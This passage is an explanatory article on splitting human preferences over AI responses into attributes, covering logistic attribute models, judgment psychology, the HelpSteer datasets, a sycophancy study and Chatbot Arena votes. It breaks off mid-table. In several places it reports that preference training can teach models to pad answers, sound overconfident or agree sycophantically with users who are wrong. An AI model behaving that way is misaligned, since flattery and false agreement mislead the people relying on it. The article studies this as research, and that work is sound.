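# Breaking Human Preferences over AI Responses into Interpretable Attributes

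## What it means to split a preference into attributes

Developers of AI models learn what people want largely by asking them to compare responses. A person, called the rater, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The recorded pick is called a pairwise preference. Raters may be paid annotators, survey participants or ordinary chatbot users. Splitting preferences into attributes means explaining many such picks by nameable properties of the responses, such as correctness, length or politeness, and estimating how much each property counts.

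Suppose a user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. Response A is one sentence that gives the answer as about a week. Response B is a hundred words longer, opens with a friendly remark, adds storage tips and wrongly gives the figure as two weeks. The rater picks B. The dataset records the prompt, both responses and the choice of B, but not the reason for it. The rater may have liked the tips, the tone or the look of a fuller answer. She may also have believed the wrong figure, spotted the error and forgiven it, or pressed the wrong key. All of these explanations fit the record equally well, and a developer would want to react differently to each.

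### From choices to reward models

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference dataset as the product of three steps. Someone, often the rater, supplies a prompt; one or more language models generate candidate responses; and someone, usually a human, labels the better one. Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a score meant to predict human choice. Usually, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first of two responses is the logistic function of the first response's score minus the second's. Finally, developers tune the language model so that its responses earn higher scores.

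No step in this chain requires knowing why the raters chose as they did. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can predict choices accurately without giving any insight into the reasons for them. This matters when raters reward qualities that developers did not intend them to reward. For example, if raters pick the longer response slightly more often whatever it contains, the reward model will give longer responses higher scores, and the language model will learn to pad. Movva and colleagues list overconfidence and sycophancy among the unintended results of such training. Sycophancy means endorsing a user's claim, view or work when it needs correction or qualification.

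One solution is to ask raters for the attributes directly, as in the HelpSteer dataset. Another is to infer the attributes from raters' choices, which requires a statistical model.

### The logistic attribute model

The basic model scores both responses on each attribute, takes the differences, multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results:

P(A chosen) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

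Here d₁ is A's score on the first attribute minus B's, and w₁ is the weight of that attribute. The sum inside the brackets is the log-odds of choosing A, and the sigmoid (or logistic) function σ turns it into a probability. A sum of zero gives 50%. The analyst estimates the weights by finding the values that make the recorded choices most likely.

With three invented weights, the egg example looks like this:

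| Attribute | One unit | Weight | A minus B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | right instead of wrong | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Length | 100 words | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Friendliness | one point on a scale | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |

The contributions sum to 0.3, so the odds of choosing A are e^0.3, or about 1.35 to 1, which is a probability of 57%. If B had given the right figure, the sum would have been −0.9 and A's probability 29%. The error therefore lowers B's chance of being chosen from 71% to 43%. Since B still wins 43% of the time under these weights, a single vote for B doesn't show that the weights are wrong. Estimating them precisely takes many choices, over pairs that differ in many ways.

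The weights also show how much of one attribute offsets another. Correctness adds 1.2 to a response's score and every hundred words add 0.5, so a wrong response that is 240 words longer than a right one, and equally friendly, has an even chance of winning. These trade-offs are probably the most useful thing to read off such a model. Probabilities are less convenient, because the same weight changes them by different amounts depending on where they start. Adding 0.5 to a response's score raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62%, but from 95% to only 97%.

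Published versions of this method vary. Movva and colleagues fit one attribute at a time, together with the difference in word count, because raters in many datasets favour longer responses. They also rescale each attribute so that one unit is one standard deviation within the dataset. A weight of 0.5 then means that one standard deviation more of the attribute multiplies the odds of being chosen by e^0.5, about 1.65. However, rescaling makes the unit depend on the dataset. Two groups of raters who care equally about an extra hundred words will get different standardised weights for length if the responses in one dataset vary more in length.

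### What a weight leaves open

A weight describes an association, and Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure their features causally affect what raters prefer. If the better language models in a dataset also write more bullet lists, lists will get a positive weight even if raters never notice formatting. They add that a model can learn a feature that isn't causal, so the weight on lists can help predict what training will produce even when it reveals little about why raters chose as they did.

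Unmeasured attributes cause a related problem. In the egg example, the storage tips may have won the vote, but the table has no row for tips. Since longer responses tend to contain more tips, the analysis will attribute their effect to length. Psychologists have met the same problem in studies of how people predict things like test scores or the weather. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled such studies and examined whether the part of people's judgments that the measured information didn't explain was still related to the truth. The correlation was only 0.03 when experimenters gave people the information as explicit values. It was 0.13 when people had to work out the values for themselves, as raters of AI responses always do. Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that these judges were using information the investigators had left out.

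A dataset cannot measure a preference for an attribute on which the paired responses never differ. Movva and colleagues give the example of a dataset where both responses in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones. In the formula, d is then zero for every pair and any weight fits equally well, so the absence of an estimate should not be read as indifference. They therefore separate measurable preferences, the attributes that vary within pairs, from expressed preferences, the attributes that predict the choice.

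A weighted sum can fit raters' judgments well even if they don't add things up in their heads. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, showed that a judge whose ratings follow the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY is, for positive values, indistinguishable from one whose ratings follow X + Y. He borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two crystals can have the same chemical formula but different structures. One psychologist he studied described judging sociability from complex patterns of test scores. A model built to follow that description correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91.

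### Attributes that move together

Length and detail usually rise together, which makes their separate weights hard to trust. In the extreme case, the longer response in every pair is also more detailed, by the same number of units. If the true weights are 0.3 for length and 0.5 for detail, the log-odds for a one-unit difference in both are 0.8, and the data determine only that total. Weights of 0.8 and 0, 0 and 0.8, or 1.5 and −0.7 predict every choice equally well. If five pairs in a hundred break the pattern, the split of the 0.8 depends entirely on those five, so a few careless votes among them can shift weight from one attribute to the other.

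Hoffman gives a less extreme case from a statistics textbook. One piece of information correlates 0.4 with a judge's ratings, a second does not correlate with them, and the two correlate 0.707 with each other. Regression returns standardised weights of 0.8 and −0.566. The second piece gets a large negative weight even though it is useless on its own for predicting the ratings, and it would get the same weight even if the judge had never seen it.

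Hoffman proposed replacing such weights with "relative weights", which multiply each regression weight by the attribute's own correlation with the judgment and divide by the share of variance explained. In his example the relative weights are 1 and 0. He also considered a judge who estimates intelligence from high-school ratings and ignores the father's IQ, which is printed on the same sheet and closely related to those ratings. He showed that the father's IQ would not gain weight merely from this association, but his argument requires both items to be in the regression. If the school rating correlates 0.8 with the judgments and 0.7 with the father's IQ, then the father's IQ correlates 0.56 with the judgments even though the judge ignored it. Its standardised weight is zero when both items are in the regression, but 0.56 if the school rating is left out.

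Relative weights may not be the right tool for AI responses. Imagine a rater who rewards detail but, for a given amount of detail, dislikes length. Longer responses tend to contain more detail, so the two effects can cancel and leave length uncorrelated with her ratings. Hoffman's numbers fit this case, with weights of 0.8 for detail and −0.566 for length, but here the negative weight reflects a real dislike, which length's relative weight of zero hides. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for the ordinary regression weight in raw units, because it gives the expected change in the rating per unit of the attribute and stays the same when the correlations among attributes change. This weight seems better for predicting what would happen if a response were shorter and otherwise the same, as long as the model includes the attributes that matter.

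### Where the method comes from

The idea of splitting a judgment into parts did not begin with AI. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who worked mainly on perception, held that people cannot observe most of what they want to know and must infer it from imperfect cues. Dhami, Stewart and their co-authors (2025) explain the resulting "lens model" with the everyday cases of a physician judging how severe a disease is and a forecaster predicting tomorrow's weather from today's temperature. The cues act like a lens through which the person views the object.

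Kenneth Hammond took the model from perception to clinical judgment in 1955. He wanted researchers to treat the clinician as "an instrument to be understood in terms of a probability model" (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*). In a study by his student Todd, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from Rorschach inkblot tests. For each clinician, Hammond used four cues from the test to fit a regression to the estimates for 39 patients, then predicted the estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85. The regressions also showed that some clinicians relied on cues that had no bearing on intelligence, while others neglected cues that did.

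Todd could check the clinicians' judgments against IQ scores. A second student, Herring, had no such measure for judgments of how patients would respond to anaesthesia, so Hammond compared the regression models of two clinicians with each other. Most later work followed this second approach, known as policy capturing or judgment analysis, which describes how a person weighs information without testing whether the person is right. Preference data mostly lack an outside measure too. One can look up how long eggs keep, but no measurement establishes which response is better overall.

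In *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (1971), Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed several hundred studies of how people use information in judgment. They found two schools that had little contact with each other, a Bayesian one that compared people's reasoning with the rules of probability and a regression one that fitted weights to their judgments. Edwards (1971), in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing*, wrote the common form of most explicit psychological models as R = ax + by + cz + … + e, where the response R is a weighted sum of features plus error. The attribute model above has the same form, except that a choice between two texts replaces the numerical rating and the sum goes through a logistic function. Edwards also credited Brunswik's followers with worrying about correlated cues at least twenty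 years before the Bayesians did.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) has since applied the lens model to ratings of AI responses. In their account, a reader infers informativeness from cues in the text rather than observing it directly. The perceived attribute therefore differs from the features a researcher can count, such as length, formatting or refusal language.

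### Why two raters choose differently

A rater in the egg example might have the three weights in the table but not know how long eggs keep. She would see no difference in correctness between the two responses, so the sum would be −0.9 and she would pick A 29% of the time instead of 57%. A researcher who scores correctness against a reference book would see her choosing wrong answers and mistakenly conclude that she gives correctness little weight, when she gives it the same weight but perceives it differently.

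Another rater sees the error but gives correctness a weight of only 0.4, and he picks A 38% of the time. The two raters are hard to tell apart from their choices alone. Telling this second rater the right figure would not change his choices, but it would bring the first rater back to picking A 57% of the time.

A third rater has the same priorities as those in the table but applies them erratically because she is tired or hurried. In a logistic model, this makes all her weights smaller, say 0.6, 0.25 and 0.2. Her chance of picking A drops to 54%, but her rate of exchange is still 240 words for one error. Comparing a single weight across raters can therefore make carelessness look like a difference in taste. Ratios between weights are safer to compare, but they are very imprecise when each rater has made few choices.

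The older literature dealt thoroughly with weighting and inconsistency. Dhami and Mumpower list four sources of conflict between judges: different weights, different ideas of how a cue relates to the thing judged, different rules for combining cues, and imperfect consistency. They do not list differing perception of the cues, which makes sense for the type of experiment Hoffman recommended, where every judge received the same numbers on a sheet so that the information was unambiguous. Two people reading a long AI response are not given its attributes as numbers, so they may perceive them differently.

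Researchers repeat cases to detect inconsistent judgments. In a study of British judges' bail decisions that Dhami and Mumpower describe, 7 of the 41 cases were duplicates. Researchers cannot run this check on preference datasets that show each pair of responses once, to one rater, so they cannot separate raters' slips from unmeasured reasons in whatever the attributes fail to explain.

Inconsistency can produce more disagreement than one might expect. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, give an approximate formula for numerical judgments, in which the correlation between two people's judgments equals the match between their policies times the consistency of each person. Consistency here means how closely a weighted sum fits the person's judgments, so it also falls when the analyst has missed a cue. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean consistency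 of 0.80 across 259 judgment tasks. By the formula, two people with that consistency and identical policies would correlate at only 0.64. In experiments by Berndt Brehmer, pairs of people with conflicting policies worked on problems together. Their policies grew more alike, but they kept disagreeing because each person applied the new policy less consistently than the old one.

The opposite error is also possible. When cues correlate strongly, people with different policies reach similar judgments, which Dhami and Mumpower call false agreement. A rater who rewards length and a rater who rewards detail will choose the same response whenever the longer one is also more detailed.

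Researchers disagree about how to interpret stable differences in weighting. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise*, class them as unwanted variability. Doherty and colleagues object that a person's weighting policy reflects goals, values, training and experience, and that differences between policies are often grounds for an honest difference of opinion. They do not deny that averaging can be useful. In one study of hiring by 16 insurance managers, a weighted sum fitted the managers' average judgment better than it fitted any single manager's judgments. But averaging merges people's different policies as well as cancelling their occasional mistakes, and training a reward model on pooled choices does both.

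## Ratings of each response on several attributes

When raters only choose between responses, the analyst has to infer which attributes mattered. The most direct alternative is to ask raters to score every response on every attribute. The analyst can then regress the overall score on the others. Nvidia has released a series of datasets based on such scores, called HelpSteer, along with the instructions its raters followed.

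Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) began the series with *HelpSteer* because existing preference datasets did not specify what made one response more helpful than another. The team had an Nvidia model write four responses to each of about 10,500 prompts, many of which asked for a summary, rewrite or classification of a supplied text. About 200 raters in the United States scored the responses after a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Each response got its scores from one rater, who did not compare it with the other three. This saves work, since comparing every pair of four responses would take six comparisons instead of four ratings. After quality checks, 37,120 scored responses remained.

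*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five attributes but changed how the prompts, responses and ratings were collected. Most prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. The two responses to each prompt came from different sources, mainly several generations of Nvidia models. At least three raters, from a pool of about 1,000, scored each response, and the final dataset has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. Each rater now scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better response would get a much higher score. The ratings are therefore partly comparative, although each response still gets its own scores.

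### The five attributes

In both datasets, raters gave each response a whole number from 0 to 4 on five scales. The guidelines define them roughly as follows:

- Helpfulness is how useful the response is overall. A 4 fully matches the spirit of the request, and a 0 misses the essence of what the user wanted.
- Correctness means that the response rests on facts, contains no mistakes and covers everything the instruction requires.
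- Coherence means that the response is clear, easy to follow and consistent in content and style, without contradictions or repetition.
- Complexity runs from language that children can understand (0) to the language of an expert (4).
- Verbosity runs from the shortest possible answer (0) to a long, wordy or very detailed one (4), given what the prompt calls for. Two responses of equal length can therefore get different scores.

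Ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence measure how good a response is, while ratings for complexity and verbosity only describe it. A 4 for verbosity therefore doesn't mean that the response is good or bad.

HelpSteer's correctness rating depends on whether a response does the task as well as whether its statements are true. In one worked example from the guidelines, the task is to summarize a passage on blue light in two sentences. One response just copies the opening sentence, which says that blue light is naturally present in sunlight. It contains nothing false and gets 4 for coherence, but it gets only 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness because it doesn't do the task. HelpSteer2 renamed the scale "Correctness/Completeness".

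The scores also record raters' perceptions, which can be mistaken. HelpSteer2's raters could mark a correctness score as unsure, but a rater who is confident that boiled eggs keep for two weeks will give a response that makes this false claim a 4 for correctness, and probably a high score for helpfulness too.

### Agreement between raters, and what cleaning removed

HelpSteer2 measures agreement with a weighted form of kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Each disagreement counts by the square of the gap, so a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1. In the figures of Wang and colleagues, agreement rose in two steps:

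| Attribute | First ratings | Gain from clearer guidance and checks | Gain from dropping disputed prompts | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 | 0.548 |

Some of the improvement came from better instructions, in which Nvidia and its contractor, Scale AI, settled edge cases such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. The rest came from discarding ratings. If the first three raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more people scored the response, and the team kept the three most similar ratings. Scale AI reviewed every rating at least twice and removed ratings from people it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed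 with others. Finally, Nvidia dropped prompts if raters still differed by more than two points on the helpfulness of either response, which removed about 10% of the samples. In total, about half of all annotations were left out of the dataset.

Keeping only the most similar ratings raises measured agreement even when raters answer at random. Suppose five raters answer yes or no by tossing a coin. At least three coins must land the same way, so the three most similar answers always agree perfectly. A five-point scale weakens this effect without removing it. The effect on HelpSteer2 as a whole was limited because responses had 3.41 raters on average, so only about a fifth had five.

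A bigger worry is that the discarded ratings include honest differences of taste. Suppose five people rate the helpfulness of a long, thorough answer as 4, 4, 3, 1 and 1, because three of them like thoroughness and two wanted something short. Keeping only the three most similar ratings, 4, 4 and 3, raises the average from 2.6 to 3.7. The answer then passes the final filter and appears in the dataset as one that everyone liked.

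Removing people who consistently disagree with others is even riskier, since a rater with a stable minority taste will also consistently disagree. Agreement with other raters can't distinguish these people from careless raters, but repeating cases, as in the study of bail decisions, could. Wang and colleagues tolerated gaps of up to two points because disagreement can come from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences" as well as from misunderstanding the task.

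Some evidence suggests that filtering helps with training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on pairwise choices filtered in much the same way. The model trained on filtered data scored 93.7 on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Putting the most disputed 10% of the samples back lowered the score to 92.7, and using every rater's choice instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3. However, RewardBench has one right answer per pair, so it measures the benefit of removing noise but not the loss of a minority's tastes.

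The low agreement figures for coherence are less worrying than they look because coherence scores were high, averaging 3.64 out of 4. When raters give nearly every response a 4, they often agree by chance. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement, so a few 3s and 2s can lower it sharply.

### How closely each attribute tracks helpfulness

Both papers report each attribute's correlation with helpfulness. Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, which is the proportion of the variation in one score that a linear function of the other accounts for.

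| Attribute | Correlation in HelpSteer | Shared variance | Correlation in HelpSteer2 | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 73% | 0.94 | 89% |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 40% | 0.50 | 25% |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 6% | 0.18 | 3% |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 7% | 0.06 | 0.4% |

These percentages overlap, and for HelpSteer they add up to 125%. Wang and colleagues regressed helpfulness on all four attributes and found that together they explain 73.0% of its variance. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, so the other three add only about 0.3 percentage points. They report that every attribute contributed significantly, but with 37,120 responses even a negligible contribution is statistically significant.

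Coherence shares 40% of its variance with helpfulness, yet it adds almost nothing to the prediction of helpfulness once correctness is in the regression. This can only happen if coherence and correctness scores are closely related, and the published figures imply a correlation between about 0.70 and 0.79. That is high for two qualities with such different definitions, though weaker models may well write text that is both muddled and wrong.

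The differences between the two datasets could reflect changes in the responses rather than in what raters cared about. Wang and colleagues conclude from the drop in the verbosity correlation that length influenced HelpSteer2's raters less. But average response length also tripled, from about 500 characters to about 1,500, and average verbosity rose from 1.53 to 2.00, which the guidelines call "average length". Suppose that helpfulness is highest at a verbosity of 2 and falls off on both sides. Among mostly short responses, the wordier ones will then be more helpful and the correlation will be positive. In a dataset centred on 2, the gains below that point cancel the losses above it and the correlation is close to zero, so raters with the same taste could have produced both correlations.

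Wang and colleagues suggest that facts matter more once nearly all responses are coherent. They may be right, but two simpler explanations are enough to account for the rise in the correlation for correctness from 0.85 to 0.94. One is that HelpSteer2's responses varied more in quality, and correlations rise with the spread of the data. The standard deviation for correctness was 1.27, against 0.99 in HelpSteer. By the standard correction formula, this difference alone would raise the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.90.

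HelpSteer2's scores are also averages over several raters, while each HelpSteer score came from one, and averaging can raise the correlation between two attributes. Suppose 15% of the variance in each attribute's score comes from rater errors unrelated to the other score, which gives a correlation of 0.85. If raters otherwise agree, averaging three of them cuts the error variance to a third and raises the correlation to 85 / (85 + 5), or 0.94.

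### Why correctness and helpfulness nearly coincide

The 0.94 correlation between correctness and helpfulness could mean that people find a response useful mainly because it is right. An experiment in the HelpSteer paper offers some support for this. Wang and colleagues trained a language model on responses labelled with the attribute scores, then repeated the training with one attribute left out each time. They tested the models on MT Bench, where GPT-4 grades helpfulness from 1 to 10. Leaving out correctness lowered the score from 7.54 to 6.92, while leaving out any other single attribute lowered it to between 7.07 and 7.17. But on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, leaving out coherence, complexity or verbosity did more damage than leaving out correctness. Differences of this size are probably too erratic to settle much, and the MT Bench grades come from GPT-4, not from the people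 who rated the responses.

Another possibility is that raters form a general impression of a response and let it influence every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. For example, a rater who likes an answer could give it a 4 for helpfulness and then a 4 for correctness without much checking. The weak correlations for complexity and verbosity are consistent with this, because neither end of those scales is better, so a favourable impression wouldn't push the score in either direction. A halo effect would also explain the close relationship between coherence and correctness in HelpSteer.

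In HelpSteer2's final filter, Nvidia dropped prompts because raters disagreed about helpfulness, regardless of their other scores. This raised agreement by 0.085 for helpfulness, 0.078 for correctness, 0.041 for coherence, and about 0.01 each for complexity and verbosity. So raters who disagreed about helpfulness usually disagreed about correctness too. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would a rater who misses an error and therefore scores both attributes too high.

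One could test for a halo by correlating one rater's correctness scores with another rater's helpfulness scores, using the individual annotations that HelpSteer2 released separately. A much lower correlation across raters than within the same rater would point to a halo, because one rater's private impression can't affect another's scores. This test would miss impressions that all raters share, for instance because the response is well written. Detecting those requires checking the facts independently, or changing one fact and keeping the rest of the response the same.

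Finally, the instructions may lead raters to give similar scores for helpfulness and correctness. The correctness scale gives a 0 to a response that doesn't attempt the task or is irrelevant to the prompt, and such a response can hardly score well on helpfulness. Raters also learned from worked examples in which the two scores were similar. The two papers print seven of these examples between them, and in all seven the scores are within one point of each other. The correlation is 0.91, though the sample is tiny and was chosen for teaching.

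HelpSteer2's raters also received an explicit order of priorities for choosing the better response, which they did after scoring both. The order is "Instruction Following", "Correctness", "Formatting" and "Clarity", and "Trade-offs should favor higher priority characteristics." If one answer is correct and the other is not, raters should call the correct one "much better". If two answers are otherwise tied, they should prefer the shorter one. These rules apply only to the choice, but the same people gave the ratings minutes earlier and may well have applied the same priorities to them. The 2023 guidelines contain no such list, and the correlation was already 0.85, so the list cannot be its main cause.

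The overlapping definitions are the best supported of these explanations, because they are written in the guidelines and apply to both datasets. How much a halo effect adds is unknown. Either way, the 0.94 is poor evidence that people in general value factual accuracy this highly, because it comes from trained raters who counted an incomplete answer as partly incorrect and whose instructions encouraged them to look up facts online. If a regression on these raters' choices finds a mild dislike of length, this may only mean that they followed the tie-breaking rule in their instructions.

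### Five scores or one

If correctness and helpfulness measure nearly the same thing, the extra scores should add little to a reward model. Wang and colleagues tested this by training two versions of a model on HelpSteer2, one to predict all five scores and one to predict only helpfulness. The helpfulness-only version scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the five-attribute version scored 92.4.

To rank responses, the five-attribute version must combine its five predictions into one number. The team searched for the best weights by trying values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million combinations. They ran this search on RewardBench itself, which gave the five-attribute version an advantage on that test, but it still scored slightly lower overall than the simpler model. It did better in the category that pits good responses against excellent ones, by 85.5 to 84.2.

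In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the best reward models. Top scores exceed 95%, and in some mathematics problems the format of the answer reveals which response is better.

The comparison suggests that separate scores for attributes such as coherence and verbosity add little to what the helpfulness score already shows about which response is better. It doesn't show that raters ignore these attributes, because their helpfulness score already includes whatever the attributes contributed to it. The separate scores remain useful for other purposes, such as controlling a model's responses. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write responses with requested attribute levels, and raising the requested verbosity lengthened its average response from 422 to 1,125 characters.

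The weights from an earlier search of this kind, described in the appendix to HelpSteer2, are instructive. For a reward model built on Llama 3 70B, the merged score was:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

One example in the guidelines asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 0 for the other two attributes, for a merged score of 7.6. A full sentence with the same meaning gets 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2 on the same five attributes, for a merged score of 6.7. The reply that follows the requested format correctly scores higher.

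Wang and colleagues chose these weights to separate better from worse responses on RewardBench. They didn't use any rater's choices in the calculation, so the weights don't show how much raters valued each attribute. Verbosity has a weight of −0.4, although its correlation with helpfulness in the ratings is slightly positive. When training language models, the team used only the first three terms and dropped the verbosity penalty.

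The regression weights of helpfulness and correctness are also hard to estimate separately, as they are for any two strongly correlated attributes. At a correlation of 0.94, the standard error of each weight is about three times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated.

### Ratings compared with choices

HelpSteer2's raters first scored both responses and then chose between them, which allows a direct comparison of the two methods. The choices ranged from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, and raters could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between these choices and the difference in helpfulness scores. However, the same people did both the scoring and the choosing in one sitting and probably wanted to be consistent, so the correlation might be lower if different people did each.

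Ratings lose some information because a five-point scale is coarse. In about 27% of pairs the two responses had the same helpfulness score, but raters still leaned consistently towards one response in 45.5% of those ties, or roughly one pair in eight overall. Wang and colleagues also cite survey research in which forced ranking separated people's preferences more clearly than rating scales did.

This lost information affects training. Further training on raters' actual choices between responses raised the helpfulness-only reward model's RewardBench score from 93.0 to 93.7. When the choices were instead inferred from the difference in helpfulness scores, the model scored 92.9.

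A choice between two responses shows which is better but not whether either is good. A helpfulness score of 1 means much the same for any prompt, so ratings are more suitable for filtering out bad training data.

Raters favoured the second response more often under both methods. They chose it in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and they gave it the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs, compared with 33.9% for the first. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether raters favoured the response they had read most recently or whether stronger models had happened to write more of the second responses.

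The agreement figures do not show that people agree more readily when they compare responses than when they rate them. The final kappa was 0.878 for choices and 0.791 for helpfulness ratings, but before any filtering the two were close, at 0.489 and 0.465. The last increase for choices, from 0.843 to 0.878, came from leaving out the 22% of pairs where the raters' average rounded to zero, which by definition are the hardest cases.

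HelpSteer3-Preference extends the collection of choices to 40,476 pairs, with more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. It also suggests that instructions to raters can shape their preferences. Wang and colleagues told the raters of programming answers to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code was right. They then trained a reward model on only the programming choices and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style and substance separately. The model picked the better response 94.0% of the time when that response was longer or more heavily formatted, but only 52.2% of the time, barely better than guessing, when the worse response was. Wang and colleagues attribute the 94.0% score partly to their guidelines on style.

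The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference still ask raters to score each response on five scales before choosing, but the paper describes releasing only the choices and a short justification for each. Anyone who wants to know which attributes influenced these choices has to get the attribute scores another way.

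## Choices regressed on a fixed list of attributes

Most preference datasets record only choices, but researchers can add attribute scores afterwards. They list attributes, have a language model label both responses in each pair, and regress the choices on the labels. This costs far less than training hundreds of raters, and it works on datasets that others collected for other purposes. Researchers still use fixed lists. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) regressed ratings on a set of text features and found that length had the strongest association, almost three times as large per standard deviation as that of lists and headings.

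Two earlier studies used this design to argue that people are fairly tolerant of errors and prefer responses that agree with them. Both analysed choices from 2023 or earlier, between responses from models that are now long outdated.

### Anthropic's helpfulness data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines why AI assistants often agree with users who are wrong. The researchers suspected the preference data used in training, so they analysed 15,000 pairs from a dataset of helpfulness choices collected by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

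The raters in this dataset were also the users. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. Anthropic told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts much, and they often preferred responses with broken web links. At one stage, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data. The workers' choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

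Sharma and colleagues drew up their list by having Claude 2 brainstorm attributes and then merging those with similar meanings, which left 24. For each pair of responses, GPT-4 answered one question per attribute, such as which response was more truthful, and could answer that the two were similar. The logistic attribute model took these answers as inputs, coded as +1, −1 or 0.

Sharma and colleagues fitted the model with a Laplace prior, an assumption that weights are probably close to zero. The prior penalises each weight in proportion to its size, so an attribute needs a fair amount of evidence to get a large weight. They set the prior's scale to 0.01, the value that gave the best predictions on held-out pairs.

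The fitted model predicted 71.3% of choices on 1,000 held-out pairs, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the text of the same data, predicted about 72%, so the two results are indistinguishable. This is a good result for the method because the fitted model used only two dozen labels, while the reward model used the full text.

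The individual weights were small. Having more of one attribute, with the others equal, changed a response's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences had the largest effect, raising that chance from 50% to about 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Truthfulness also had a positive weight, but it ranked fifth, behind authoritativeness, empathy and relevance as well. Sharma and colleagues plot these effects without giving exact figures, so truthfulness's weight can only be placed between 0 and 0.24.

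Matching the user's beliefs always stayed near the top of the ranking in tests that left out a sixth of the data at a time or removed one attribute at a time from the regression, although authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher.

However, the way Sharma and colleagues built the list probably helped "matches user's beliefs" rank as high as it did. That attribute combines two of the 24 labels, one for beliefs the user stated and one for beliefs the user implied, because their weights were hard to separate. This left 23 attributes in the published ranking. Truthfulness was not combined with anything, and it shared the list with "logically sound", "rigorous" and "better supported", each of which could take some of its weight. If those four had been combined, truthfulness might have come first. The paper does not discuss this possibility, but it follows from how regression divides weight among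 related attributes.

The list also has no attribute for length. It includes conciseness, but GPT-4 judged that by whether a response avoided unnecessary words and stayed on topic. If longer responses seem more authoritative or informative, the weights on those attributes will include some of the effect of length. Hiding one listed attribute at a time doesn't rule this out, because length may be more closely related to the listed attributes than they are to each other.

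### Chatbot Arena

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two models and choose the better response. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, described the data in *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023). The dataset contains 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023, with 20 models and more than 13,000 users.

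Li and colleagues kept only conversations with a single prompt and a clear winner, and sampled 5,240 of them. They sorted these into 11 groups they call scenarios. Knowledge questions and a miscellaneous group have 820 conversations each, and the other nine, which include coding, advice and unsafe requests, have 400 each.

The list has 29 attributes. Twenty-one are general, such as clarity and friendliness. Five apply only to certain prompts, for example whether the response supports a stance the user has expressed. The last three count minor, moderate and severe errors, where a severe error makes the response totally wrong. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, labelled every attribute except length, which a program measured.

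Li and colleagues print one fully labelled pair, which shows how the coding works. A user asked for a day's itinerary in Paris with no museums and, preferably, vegan meals. Some of the labels were:

| Attribute | Response A | Response B | Code for A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies constraints (0 to 3) | 3.0 | 2.2 | +1 |
| Supports the user's stances (0 to 3) | 3.0 | 1.5 | +1 |
| Severe errors | 0 | 1 | +1 |
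| Moderate errors | 1 | 4 | +1 |
| Rich information (0 to 3) | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Length in words | 102 | 346 | −1 |
| Friendliness (0 to 3) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

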